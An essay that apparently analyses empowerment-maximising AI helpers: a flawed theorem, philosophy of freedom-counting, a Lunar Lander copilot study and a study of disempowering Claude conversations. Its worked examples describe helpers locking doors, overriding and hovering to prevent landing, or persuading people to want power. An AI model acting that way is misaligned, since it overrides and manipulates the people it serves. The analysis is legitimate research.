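*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a theorem that appears to justify effective empowerment, the measure based on what the person actually does, as a route to reward. Theorem 3.1 states that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward, $e \approx 2.718$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions. It has four assumptions:

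- The person is Boltzmann-rational.
- Rewards are uniform over the states, so every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among them is equally likely.
- The person can eventually reach every state, a condition called ergodicity.
- The discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so the horizon is long.

The average in $\mathcal{J}$ runs over the whole distribution of rewards, which the paper describes as a prior over one person's objective, a set of skills, or a population. The theorem therefore implies nothing about the particular person being helped. It also gives only a lower limit on average reward, which is $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$ when $\beta = e$. A helper could raise $\mathcal{E}$ from 0.04 to 0.16, and so raise the limit from 0.2 to 0.4, while the average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.4. According to the appendix, most other distributions would need a correction favouring states that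 people are more likely to want. That correction would restore the weights that counting leaves out.

The proof has a more basic problem, and the inequality as stated is false. The proof rests on two claims. The first is that, over a long horizon, a person's action can affect the future state only as much as it reveals about their reward function. The second is that an action can reveal a lot about the reward only if it is much better than a random action. The last step compares the two sides of the inequality as $\gamma$ approaches 1 to conclude that it holds for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

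That last step fails for the person who chooses between the kitchen and the bedroom at every step. Both rooms are always reachable, so the assumptions hold. The paper scales rewards so that values stay between 0 and 1, and describes them as having a mean of zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a single choice of room affects about a hundredth of the total value, so a person with $\beta = 1$ chooses almost at random and gains an average reward of only 0.0008. Their effective empowerment is 0.005 in the theorem's natural-logarithm units. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0.07, and the right side is 0.0003.

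A longer horizon makes the mismatch worse. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the left side shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ and the right side shrinks faster, in proportion to $1-\gamma$. For any fixed $\beta$, the inequality therefore fails at every $\gamma$ below 1 that is close enough to 1. It holds trivially in the limit, where both sides are zero.

An earlier step also has a gap. One lemma limits how predictable a Boltzmann-rational person can be, based on the largest possible difference in value between actions. The next lemma uses the same limit but replaces the largest difference with an average, which the first lemma does not justify.

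The link between influence and reward is weak because random choices also count as influence. Someone who picks at random among eight rooms and stays in the one they pick has 3 bits of influence over where they end up, but does no better than chance at getting what they want. Strict ergodicity rules out this case because the person can never leave the room. The case shows that the first step of the proof needs people's actions to affect the future only through their goals.

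The experiments with ESR don't rely on the theorem, so none of this undermines them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities in the opposite direction: if a person can reliably attain many separate goals, their actions must have a lot of influence over what happens. The switchboard shows that the reverse doesn't follow.

### Comparisons that need no prior

Some comparisons come out the same whatever people want. If option B offers everything that option A offers and something more, then for every reward function $R$,

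$$\max_{a \in A} R(a) \;\le\; \max_{b \in B} R(b).$$

Adding options to a list can't make its best option worse. Since this is true for each reward function, it is also true of the average under any distribution over reward functions. For example, unlocking the door of an occupied room, with nothing else changed, leaves a capable chooser at least as well off under every prior. A designer who relies on this set-inclusion argument doesn't need to know whether the person wants to go out.

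The best reply to the charge that counting assumes a goal is that part of the ranking involves no view about what people want. With definite results and a capable chooser, every prior gives the same ranking of two options exactly when one option's set of outcomes contains the other's. If each option has an outcome that the other lacks, the ranking depends on the prior, because a prior concentrated on either option's extra outcome favours that option.

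If each of two options includes each of ten outcomes with probability one half, one option's set of outcomes contains the other's in only about 11 per cent of cases. With twenty outcomes, the figure is 0.6 per cent. Containment is more common in real assistance, because much of a helper's work consists of removing an obstacle or leaving it in place.

When neither set contains the other, a designer may still not need a precise prior. X beats Y under any prior that puts more than half the weight on X's eight outcomes. This is guaranteed if every outcome is less than four times as likely to be wanted as any other. For an option with five outcomes against one with four others, that limit falls from four times to 1.25 times. Moderate differences in what people want are therefore unlikely to overturn a large lead in the count, but they can overturn a small one. The claim that no goal is far more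 popular than the rest is still an assumption about people, and it is plainly false for goals such as eating or sleeping.

The set-inclusion argument also requires that the extra options come with no drawback, such as a delay. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to three possible final states and another leads more directly to two of the three. The first route has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct route is best for two thirds of reward functions because it reaches the two shared states sooner. Once arrival times count, neither route's options include all of the other's.

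The other condition is that the person can find the best item on the list, which fails in the case of the cupboard whose code they have forgotten. To allow for such limits, Turner and colleagues suggest averaging over what the agent would actually do for each reward function. A longer list is then not always better, as with Heitzig and Potham's menus.

Their Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 3$ finds the wanted item 95.3 per cent of the time on a two-item menu and 90.9 per cent of the time on a three-item menu. Adding a third item helps people who want it and slightly hurts everyone else. On average, it helps only if people want the third item more than about 4.5 per cent of the time. So when the chooser makes mistakes, the helper needs a prior over what people want even to decide whether to add an item to the menu.

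### People in general

Another defence accepts the prior but presents it as modest. Ellis and colleagues argue that seeking states with many choices leads a helper to actions that are "helpful for the most people". On this view, a designer who uses a broad prior over a population assumes much less than one who guesses what a single person wants.

A helper with a uniform prior over ten outcomes gives each a probability of 10 per cent, so it can't become confident in the wrong one. If people's goals are spread evenly, offering X succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a helper that infers goals does better only if it identifies the right option more often than that. When evidence about the individual is poor, counting outcomes could easily work better than inferring goals.

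But giving every outcome equal weight assumes something about what the population wants. Suppose 90 per cent of people want one of Y's outcomes. A helper that counts outcomes would still offer X and succeed 10 per cent of the time, while one that tossed a coin would succeed 50 per cent of the time. A helper that knew the population figures would offer Y and succeed 90 per cent of the time, without inferring anything about any individual. The appeal to "most people" therefore supports using real data about what people want, which may be very different from equal weights.

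Giving every outcome equal weight isn't especially cautious either. The coin-tossing helper gives each person a 50 per cent chance, whatever they want. The counting helper always succeeds for people who want one of X's outcomes and always fails everyone else. If people's goals are stable, an 80 per cent success rate means it fails the same fifth of people every time. A Bayesian helper with the same broad prior could notice these repeated failures and revise its weights, while a purely goal-agnostic one ignores the evidence.

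The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues built gives common continuations more weight than rare ones, because its language model reflects what people commonly write. This is a sensible use of population data, and it requires no belief about the particular programmer's goal.

But using population data means choosing the population. For example, a helper might be able to clear snow from either a building's ramp or its steps before the building opens. Records of everyone who enters may show that few people want the ramp, which would lead the helper to clear the steps. If it had only the records of wheelchair users, nearly all of whom want the ramp, it would clear the ramp instead.

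## Can options be counted without judging their worth?

Economists and philosophers were debating how to count options before anyone had defined empowerment. They wanted to know how much freedom of choice a person gets from an opportunity set, a list of options from which the person can pick one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that counting the options is the only way to rank these sets that satisfies three plausible axioms.

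### Three axioms and a count

Write $A \succsim B$ when set $A$ offers at least as much freedom as set $B$, $A \succ B$ when it offers more, and $A \sim B$ when they tie. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, gives the axioms in this form:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for any two options.
- Strict monotonicity: $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$ for any two different options.
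- Independence: if $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$.

The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three puts $A$ at or above $B$ exactly when $A$ has at least as many options.

A menu shows why. By indifference, $\{\text{tea}\} \sim \{\text{soup}\}$, and adding coffee to both gives $\{\text{tea, coffee}\} \sim \{\text{soup, coffee}\}$. Likewise, $\{\text{coffee}\} \sim \{\text{juice}\}$, and adding soup to both gives $\{\text{soup, coffee}\} \sim \{\text{soup, juice}\}$. So tea and coffee together offer as much freedom as soup and juice. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size tie. For sets of different sizes, adding soup to both sides of $\{\text{tea, coffee}\} \succ \{\text{tea}\}$ gives $\{\text{tea, coffee, soup}\} \succ \{\text{tea, soup}\}$. Since all sets of a given size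 tie, every larger set ranks above every smaller one.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of reachable outcomes, so it ranks sets of outcomes in the same order as counting them does. Anyone who rejects that order has to reject one of the axioms that imply it.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" and were unhappy with independence. Garnett (2015) retells their example in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*. A choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than one between a blue car and a red car. But the train alone ties with the red car alone, so by independence the two sets must still tie when the blue car is added to both.

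Klemisch-Ahlert replaces independence with a rule about range. The rule treats options as points in a space, and a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the smallest convex region that contains the existing ones. If someone can already work 10 or 40 hours a week, an offer of 50 hours adds freedom and an offer of 20 adds none. This rule handles the red car example, but its result would seem strange to a parent who wants a 20-hour job.

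### Dreadful options and excellent ones

The economist Amartya Sen objected that three dreadful options give a person less freedom than three excellent ones, even though the two sets tie when we count options. In a line that Garnett quotes, Sen called it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences".

This objection is aimed at the indifference axiom. Klemisch-Ahlert compares an option that brings good nutrition and full basic liberties with one that brings starvation and severe restrictions, and doubts that they offer equal freedom even when each is the only option available. Without the axiom, each option $x$ can have its own positive weight $\alpha(x)$:

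$$A \succsim_\alpha B \iff \sum_{x \in A} \alpha(x) \ge \sum_{x \in B} \alpha(x).$$

Every ranking that sums positive weights on the options satisfies strict monotonicity and independence, and counting is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Klemisch-Ahlert also proves that all possible weights give the same ranking of two sets only when one set contains the other, and the same is true of priors over goals. The indifference axiom, which seems the least controversial of the three, therefore determines the ranking whenever neither set contains the other.

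Adding up weights does not fully answer Sen, though. If an excellent option weighs 10 and a dreadful one weighs 1, then 31 dreadful options still have a greater total weight than three excellent ones.

*Notes on Effective Freedom* avoids the sum by considering several preference orderings the person might turn out to have. One set of options offers more effective freedom than another if, under every ordering, it contains an option preferred to everything in the other set. With a single known ordering, only the best option in each set matters. With a suitable collection of orderings, the method can reproduce Pattanaik and Xu's count.

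Sen suggested using preferences to supplement freedom of choice. According to *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, the combined ranking is fully transitive only if the person's preferences already favour more freedom among the sets being compared. Otherwise, strict comparisons are still transitive, but ties may not be. So a designer who adds preferences to a count of options can't assume the result will be a consistent score.

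### Traffic lights and worship

In *What's wrong with negative liberty*, Charles Taylor (1979) argued against theories that define freedom purely as the absence of interference. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Few people worship more than once a week, while a driver in London may stop at lights many times a day. Albania could therefore be the freer country if freedom were measured by the number of acts prevented. Taylor thought this plainly wrong, and concluded that judging how free people are requires judging which of their purposes are significant.

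An empowerment score can produce the same result. Suppose a driver reaches ten sets of lights a day, each red half the time, and could otherwise cross at any moment. The lights halve the possible crossing times, which removes 1 bit per crossing, or 3,650 bits a year. A ban on weekly worship removes one yes-or-no choice a week, or 52 bits a year. If the score counts every distinguishable history of the year, the lights reduce it by about 70 times as much as the ban does.

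A designer can avoid this by recording only which places the person visits each day. The lights then remove no bits, and the ban still removes 52. This fix is sensible, but the obvious reason for it is that a minute's delay matters less than being able to worship, which is the kind of judgment Taylor said was needed.

### The value of freedom as such

The philosopher Ian Carter has given the fullest defence of measuring freedom without weighing options by their worth. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), he distinguishes freedom's specific value, which comes from the worth of the particular things a person is free to do, from its non-specific value, which is the value of having freedom at all, whatever those things are.

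Garnett lists the usual liberal reasons for valuing freedom apart from its uses. We may be wrong about which options are good, people make discoveries by trying things that others disapprove of, and acting on one's own judgment may be part of a good life. These reasons apply even to options that currently look worthless, and are also good reasons for a helper not to trust its designer's ranking of options.

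Carter argues for a value-free measure on the grounds that the alternative makes talk of freedom redundant. If having more freedom simply means having more valuable options, one can talk about the value of the options and drop the word "freedom". Carter accepts that the options' worth matters too, but wants it measured separately. On this view, the person with three dreadful options may have as much freedom as the person with three excellent ones, and still be much worse off. Garnett makes the same point with bags of apples, where having better apples does not mean having more of them.

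In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, Carter warns that if a measure of freedom depends on how much options are worth, it becomes very hard to compare one person's freedom with another's. A devout person and a keen driver, for example, would give different weights to restrictions on worship and on driving.

Matthew Kramer, another philosopher, agrees that freedom has value apart from the worth of each option, but thinks the measure should take worth into account. He starts from the physical extent of the actions open to a person and applies evaluative multipliers, so that important freedoms count for more. In a passage that Garnett quotes, Kramer argues that people make mistakes about which freedoms matter, but "very often their judgements prove to be correct". Carter replies that the multipliers still depend on the worth of particular freedoms, so the result mixes the amount of freedom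 with its specific value.

Kramer's multipliers don't apply to bits, but a similar device would fix the traffic-light case. Any multiplier above about 70 on the choice to worship would make the ban count as the greater loss. The designer would have to defend that number openly, which seems better than hiding the same judgment in a decision about what to record.

### What is one option?

Counting options without judging their worth still requires deciding what counts as one option. The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that there is no neutral way to decide this. Any way of dividing what people can do into options rests on assumptions about what people might normally want, so every measure is biased against original or unusual purposes.

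Carter proposes a physical unit, so that freedom grows with the extent of the changes a person can make to the world. This is meant to stop trivial variations from counting for much. A shop with 21 brands of washing powder does not offer three times as much freedom as a shop with seven, because a customer with one brand can already wash clothes, and another brand mainly adds the option of taking a different box off the shelf.

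Kramer found this inconsistent with Carter's view that the things to count are combinations of actions a person can perform together. On that view, washing clothes is counted once with each brand, so the count again includes trivial variations. Carter responded in 2004 that the formula was probably at fault, and kept the claim about washing powder.

Garnett adds a problem that a better formula would not obviously solve. One restaurant offers 50 varieties of wine and another offers 50 merlots. Drinking any of them has much the same physical consequences, yet the first list is clearly more varied. Empowerment also fails to distinguish the lists if it counts each bottle as an outcome, since both give 5.6 bits. Another of Garnett's examples is replacing a fridge of 50 identical cans of Coke with one of 500. By the same count, that would add 3.3 bits, slightly more than three weeks of freedom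 to worship would add.

Measuring variety instead still requires judgment. Most people think a choice between becoming a baseball pitcher and a poet is wider than one between becoming a baseball pitcher and a shortstop. Someone who sorted careers by their first letter would disagree. We sort them as we do because of our practical interests, and Garnett accepts that this makes judgments of variety value-laden. But they are less contentious than judgments of worth. People who disagree about abortion can agree that contraception and abortion differ more than two packets of the same contraceptive do.

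Garnett therefore recommends considering how many options a person has, how varied they are and how much they are worth. The plain count is a partial safeguard in case our way of sorting options is too narrow. How much weight it should get depends on how strongly one wants to stay neutral between ways of life, and Garnett thinks only philosophical argument can settle that.

### Two verdicts on an empowerment score

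Someone persuaded by Sen or Taylor would conclude that bits of empowerment do not measure how free a person is, because the score does not depend on how good the options are. To help someone become freer, the helper would have to weight the options using either the person's preferences or a view about which purposes matter.

Carter would be more favourable, with reservations. Carter calls a concept value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms, and value-independent if the definition can be justified without ethical reasons. The formula for channel capacity is value-free because it contains only probabilities, so it is a candidate for measuring how much freedom someone has, once the designer has chosen the units. But Carter does not endorse a simple count of options, and would not want a helper to maximise the amount of freedom while ignoring its specific value.

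Carter also doesn't claim that a measure of freedom has to be value-independent, and gives ethical reasons for using the physical unit. This is a reasonable reply to Sugden, because a measure can be useful even if people chose it for ethical reasons. But it suggests that designers who use an empowerment score would still have to make ethical decisions.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced the definition problem in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. Because they could see only single transcripts, they set aside how many options a person has in life and studied what they call situational disempowerment. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value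 judgments are inauthentic to their own values, or their actions are misaligned with those values.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince the person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into an attitude to nature that isn't theirs, or draft a public comment that fails to express their view. The paper uses "values" to mean deep guiding principles, not passing preferences.

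Two of the three conditions refer to the person's own values, which a transcript rarely shows, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential. For example, it counted a conversation in which someone repeatedly left moral judgments to the assistant, whether or not the assistant's judgments matched theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's.

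Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

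The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. It found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and no distorted value judgments. These figures are probably too low, because the study could not detect harm to people who never noticed a problem or never returned to mention it. The ratings are also imperfect, and according to the paper, the figures should not be treated as precise rates.

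Asking users whether they were satisfied would not have solved the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average for conversations that showed signs of distorted actions, often including regret.

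Empowerment scores would miss much of this. Someone who lets an assistant write a public comment could still have written their own, so their capacity is unchanged. Effective empowerment might fall if they send whatever the assistant writes, but it would fall just as much for someone who delegates happily and gets what they want. Heitzig and Potham's measure could detect a false belief, because a misinformed person would fail at many goals, but it would not detect a change in values, because it does not depend on which goals the person has.

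Sharma and colleagues chose a definition under which even a prisoner can be empowered, by understanding the situation and acting on their own values within it. A helper guided only by that definition would have no reason to unlock the cell. Their choice doesn't show that every measure of empowerment must refer to values. The paper leaves the question of how AI narrows people's options to future work, and counting options can detect that kind of loss.

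## What happens when a person wants to give up options?

Reaching a goal often closes off others. Someone who accepts a job in Leeds can't also take one in Cardiff that starts the same day, so they have fewer options left. The commitment objection is that a helper maximising the number of options has a reason to keep people from choosing, even when the choice is what they wanted.

### A lobby with one-way doors

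Suppose a lobby has two chairs and leads to six rooms, each with a door that locks for good behind whoever goes in. The person can be in either chair or any room one step from now, which makes 8 outcomes, or 3 bits. They know which room they want and will enter it at once, after which they have 0 bits for ever. If the helper locks all six doors first, the person can only move between the chairs, which gives 1 bit at every step. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the totals are

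$$\text{unlocked: } 3, \qquad \text{locked: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The helper locks the doors if $\gamma$ is above $2/3$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, locking them is worth 10 bits, compared with 3 for leaving them open. The open rooms count in the person's favour only while the person stays out of them.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. Its example is a family that has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child. Nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children for that reason. The paper's theorem about reward does not apply here, because it assumes that the person can always reach every state, and a permanent choice puts some states out of reach.

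Charlie Steiner also raised the problem of saving and never spending in the online discussion with Jacob Cannell. He added that an AI that wants you to be powerful would gain most by persuading you to want power for its own sake. Cannell replied that it would have no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals. The lobby example supports Steiner. If the helper leaves the doors open but persuades the person not to want any of the rooms, the person keeps 3 bits at every step, for a total of 30 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which is three times the total from locking the doors.

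Another participant pointed out that a helper of this kind would also oppose a person's considered decision to end their life, whatever the circumstances.

### The copilot that hovered

Du and colleagues encountered the problem with real users in Lunar Lander, where two flags mark the landing site. The player shares the controls with a copilot, a program that receives data on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 actions but not on the flags. The copilot learns by trial and error how good each action is. It overrides the player only when the player's action is worse than the best one by more than a set margin.

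They trained two versions. Both earned reward for landing at the flags, and one also earned the variance-based empowerment bonus, with a weight of 0.001. The first tests used simulated pilots with various faults. These are the percentages of successful landings with the best copilot of each kind:

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
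| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers left and right but never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Du and colleagues then tested both copilots with 20 human players, aged 21 to 49. Each player had 25 practice games, then 50 games with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. The researchers varied the order of the copilots so that practice would not favour either one. Players landed 17 per cent of the time without the bonus (standard deviation 9) and 33 per cent with it (standard deviation 7), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.0001$).

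The effect is large, although two games in three still ended in failure. It is also slightly puzzling, because before working with any player, each copilot had trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats its last action, the only one the bonus had not helped. The copilots kept learning during the 50 games with each player, but one of the paper's reviewers doubted that 50 games could teach them much.

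The players' own reports favored the bonus less clearly than the landing rates did. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also reported more control over the lander with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6). The first was the only difference on any question that remained statistically significant after a correction for asking several questions. In their comments, players said the copilot with the bonus kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the left and right thrusters, a trade-off most of them could work with.

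With a larger weight on the bonus, the copilot tended to override the pilot and concentrate on hovering, and in some cases it prevented landing altogether. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper attributed this to the formula, in which the variance falls as the craft comes in to land because more of the random trajectories end in the same place close to the ground.

The same reviewer asked why the reward included landing. The paper's general formula reserves the rest of the reward for things unrelated to the person's goal, but in Lunar Lander it rewarded success at that goal. A copilot that can see 20 recent actions and earns reward for landing at hidden flags has an incentive to infer where the flags are. The reviewer therefore considered this copilot a mixture of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented help, which the paper presents as future work. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) also discusses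 copilots trained on a reward signal under the heading of implicit goal inference.

The study compared implicit goal inference with and without a bonus for stability, and the bonus helped a good deal. But this is not evidence that a helper with no information about goals can help someone land. The fairest test of that would have been a copilot trained on the bonus alone, and the hovering suggests that it would probably have failed.

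### Would a more far-sighted copilot land?

Cannell blamed the hovering on the game being short. He imagined a longer game in which fuel is limited, running out means a fatal crash, and a safe landing begins a mission lasting years. In that game, a helper that looks far enough ahead would land.

Whether it would depends on what the person can do afterwards. Suppose hovering gives $u$ bits at every step, and landing gives nothing at first but $w$ bits at every later step. The discounted totals are

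$$\text{hover: } \frac{u}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{land now: } \frac{\gamma w}{1-\gamma},$$

so the helper lands only if $\gamma w > u$. With $u = 3$ and $w = 4$, Cannell is right. A short-sighted helper hovers, and one with $\gamma$ above 0.75 lands. With $w = 2$, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, and patience makes things worse. The advantage of hovering grows from 4 bits at $\gamma = 0.5$ to 102 bits at $\gamma = 0.99$.

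Limited fuel changes this less than one might expect, because waiting one more step is worthwhile whenever $u > \gamma w$, however much fuel is left. With $w = 2$, the helper would keep the pilot waiting and land on the last of the fuel. In the actual game, landing ends play, so $w$ is zero, and a longer game with the same rules would mean more hovering. In Cannell's example, landing is worthwhile because years of mission follow touchdown, so the helper gives up options now to have more later.

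Many commitments are investments in this sense. A medical student, for example, gives up several years of freedom and ends up with more choices than before. Other commitments leave people with fewer options. If having a child cuts a family's holiday destinations from eight to four, the family loses 1 bit a year, so a helper that looks 18 years ahead counts a loss of 18 bits, while one that looks a year ahead counts 1. Children also make possible some activities that childless people can't do, and a helper with a suitable list of features might find that these gains outweigh the losses. Even so, the helper's support would depend on that calculation, which would surprise parents.

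Promises are an even harder case, because part of the value of a marriage vow, or of a recovering gambler's request that the casino turn them away, is that it rules out options. One could fairly reply that the gambler keeps more money and therefore more options, but that doesn't apply to someone who sincerely takes a vow of poverty.

Stephen Zhao's example in the same discussion was an environmentalist who volunteers to be tied to a tree. The protester gives up nearly all freedom of movement to gain influence over whether the tree stands. A helper could recognise this as a good exchange if it modelled how the loggers would react and included the tree's fate in its list of outcomes. Otherwise it would try to cut the protester free.

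### Paying for the lost options

The simplest repair is the one Du and colleagues used, which adds a reward for the task and gives empowerment a fixed weight $c$. If landing earns a reward of $G$ and hovering earns a bonus of $b$ at each step, the helper lands only if

$$c < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,G}{b}.$$

With invented values of $G = 100$, $b = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 0.02. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 lowers it to 0.002. A weight that is safe in one task can therefore stop people from finishing another that lasts longer or offers more options. Du and colleagues chose their weight by tuning. One reviewer thought the weight critical enough to need a much fuller treatment, and another worried that an overly aggressive copilot might change how people behave.

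This repair requires less than full goal inference, but someone still has to know what kind of goal people have. In Lunar Lander, the goal is to land, and only the place is unknown. The same holds for a wheelchair that docks at desks or a robot arm that picks up cups. For those products, a designer can quickly write the task reward and use empowerment to steady the controls. A designer can't write such a reward for a general household helper. Even in Lunar Lander, if a player only wanted to fly around, the copilot would keep trying to land.

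### Noticing that someone has decided

Zhao sketched a different arrangement, in which the helper would have one mode that raises empowerment and another that infers the person's goal and assists with it. A higher-level module would switch between them when the person intends to commit. Zhao thought the idea was problematic for many reasons.

Detecting a commitment at least takes less information than identifying a goal. In the lobby, the helper would need to know only that the person is about to enter some room on purpose. It could then stop counting options and get out of the way, without knowing which room or why. This works when the person can finish alone, but it fails in Lunar Lander, where the helper would be handing the controls back to someone who will probably crash. The simulated pilot that made a mistake 30 per cent of the time landed on its own in only 11.6 per cent of games.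 If the person needs help to carry out the decision, the helper has to know what the decision was, and the second mode is ordinary goal inference with its usual risks.

Du and colleagues suggest switching the other way, from goal inference to empowerment, when the inference has gone wrong, for instance when a helper has put an obstacle on top of what the person wants. This seems the more promising direction, because it is easier to recognise that a person is stuck than that they have made up their mind.

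A person can also announce a decision, and Heitzig and Potham designed their helper to make that possible. Their 2025 version uses a deliberately pessimistic model of the person, in which the person expects the worst action the helper has not ruled out. The helper can therefore raise the person's computed power by binding itself in advance, either by labelling its buttons accurately or by promising to respond to certain spoken orders in certain ways. The person supplies the goal by pressing a button, so the helper never has to guess it. I think this repair needs the least goal inference, at least for goals that fit on a button.

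 The helper still has to understand the order, and loosely worded orders bring interpretation back.

It is less clear that a patient helper would promise to carry out an irreversible order. Heitzig and Potham argue that their helper may ask for confirmation, because delay keeps the person in charge for longer. They argue it will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal. But their worked example sets the helper's patience to zero, so the helper ignores any power the person loses after the order. The helper also cannot refuse in this example and can choose only how many times to ask. If it had some patience, the later loss of power would count against obeying, as it does in the lobby.

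### Letting the weights learn

Heitzig and Potham propose updating the weights on possible goals, which would let a helper support a commitment once the evidence for it was strong enough.

Suppose a craft hovers above four landing pads, and the pilot wants one of them. If the helper keeps hovering, the pilot reaches the pad they want 60 per cent of the time, whichever it is. If the helper steers down to pad 1, the craft certainly lands there and can't take off again. Let $q$ be the helper's belief that the pilot wants pad 1. With the exponent $\zeta$ from the formula for individual power, the two choices score

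$$\text{hover: } 0.6^{\zeta}, \qquad \text{land on pad 1: } q.$$

At first $q$ is 25 per cent, so the helper hovers. Now the pilot starts pushing the stick towards pad 1. Suppose a pilot who wants pad 1 pushes that way 40 per cent of the time, and a pilot who wants any other pad does so 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each push doubles the weight of pad 1 relative to each of the others, so after $n$ pushes

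$$q = \frac{2^{\lambda n}}{2^{\lambda n} + 3}.$$

Heitzig and Potham don't specify the form of the learning rate. In this report it is $\lambda$, an exponent on the evidence, where 1 means full Bayesian learning and 0 means no learning.

| Pushes towards pad 1 | No learning ($\lambda = 0$) | Half speed ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Full speed ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 32% | 40% |
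| 2 | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 3 | 25% | 49% | 73% |
| 5 | 25% | 65% | 91% |

A helper that maximises the pilot's chance of success has $\zeta = 1$ and lands once $q$ passes 60 per cent. That takes three pushes at full speed and five at half speed, and it never happens without learning.

With $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, the threshold drops to 36 per cent. At full speed the helper lands after a single push, even though there is only a 40 per cent chance that the pilot wants pad 1 and waiting would have given the pilot a 60 per cent chance of success. When combined with a belief about goals, the exponent's extra weight on reliable options makes the helper favour a sure landing on what is probably the wrong pad. The exponent has no effect once the helper is certain of the goal, but most of the difficult decisions come before then.

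Heitzig and Potham also mention a rate of unlearning, which makes sense for people who change their minds. But if unlearning is fast enough, the commitment problem never goes away. Suppose that after each push at full speed, the belief drifts 30 per cent of the way back to equal weights. Then $q$ levels off at 60 per cent, and the helper with $\zeta = 1$ keeps hovering however often the pilot pushes.

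This repair brings back all the parts of goal inference: a list of goals, a prior, and a model of how people with each goal behave. A pilot who wants a fifth pad beyond pad 1 will push the same way as one who wants pad 1, and after three pushes the full-speed helper will land them on the wrong pad. Slower learning only delays that mistake. The helper's advantage over plain goal inference is that it behaves reasonably in the meantime, keeping all four pads within reach until the evidence favours one.

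### A robot that hands over the plates

In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a household robot along these lines and tested it in simulated apartments, where it helped either a human player or a planning program. They describe its behaviour as ranging from goal-agnostic strategies to goal-specific plans.

The robot keeps a set of guesses, each with a possible goal and a predicted plan for reaching it. It drops a guess when the person does something the plan doesn't include, and draws new guesses when none are left. It then looks for a useful intermediate step. The main term in a step's value is the share of guesses that include it, multiplied by the time the robot would save. Smaller terms penalise the robot's effort and unnecessary changes to the home, so it tends to put back things that nobody turns out to need.

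In their illustration, the person picks up two forks. The robot concludes that they are laying two places but can't tell whether they will use the dining table or the coffee table, so it hands over two plates. Handing over the plates might save 4 steps, and laying them on the correct table 6. If the tables are equally likely, laying the plates on one of them saves an average of only $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ steps, so handing them over is better. The robot starts laying the dining table itself only when it is more than two-thirds sure that the person will use that table.

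The robot outperformed all the alternatives that Puig and colleagues tested, but its cautious behaviour still depends on goal inference. It hands over plates because nearly all its guesses about the goal include plates, and those guesses come from a neural network trained on recordings of household tasks. Puig and colleagues think this dependence is unavoidable, and argue that help without knowledge of goals would often be counterproductive in real homes. Their robot avoids the commitment problem because it never values open options for their own sake and waits only when it is unsure what to do.

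### Empowerment as a limit

Heitzig and Potham also raise the possibility that a helper could infer its user's goals and assist with them, as in an assistance game. It would be limited to actions that are not expected to reduce people's long-term power below its present level.

This protects people from an overconfident helper, but it brings the commitment objection back in a stricter form. The person in the lobby has 3 bits of power now and would have none after entering a room. If only their power counts, the rule forbids the helper to take them to the blue room, even when it is certain, and correct, that they want to go there.

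## Whose options count when people share a world?

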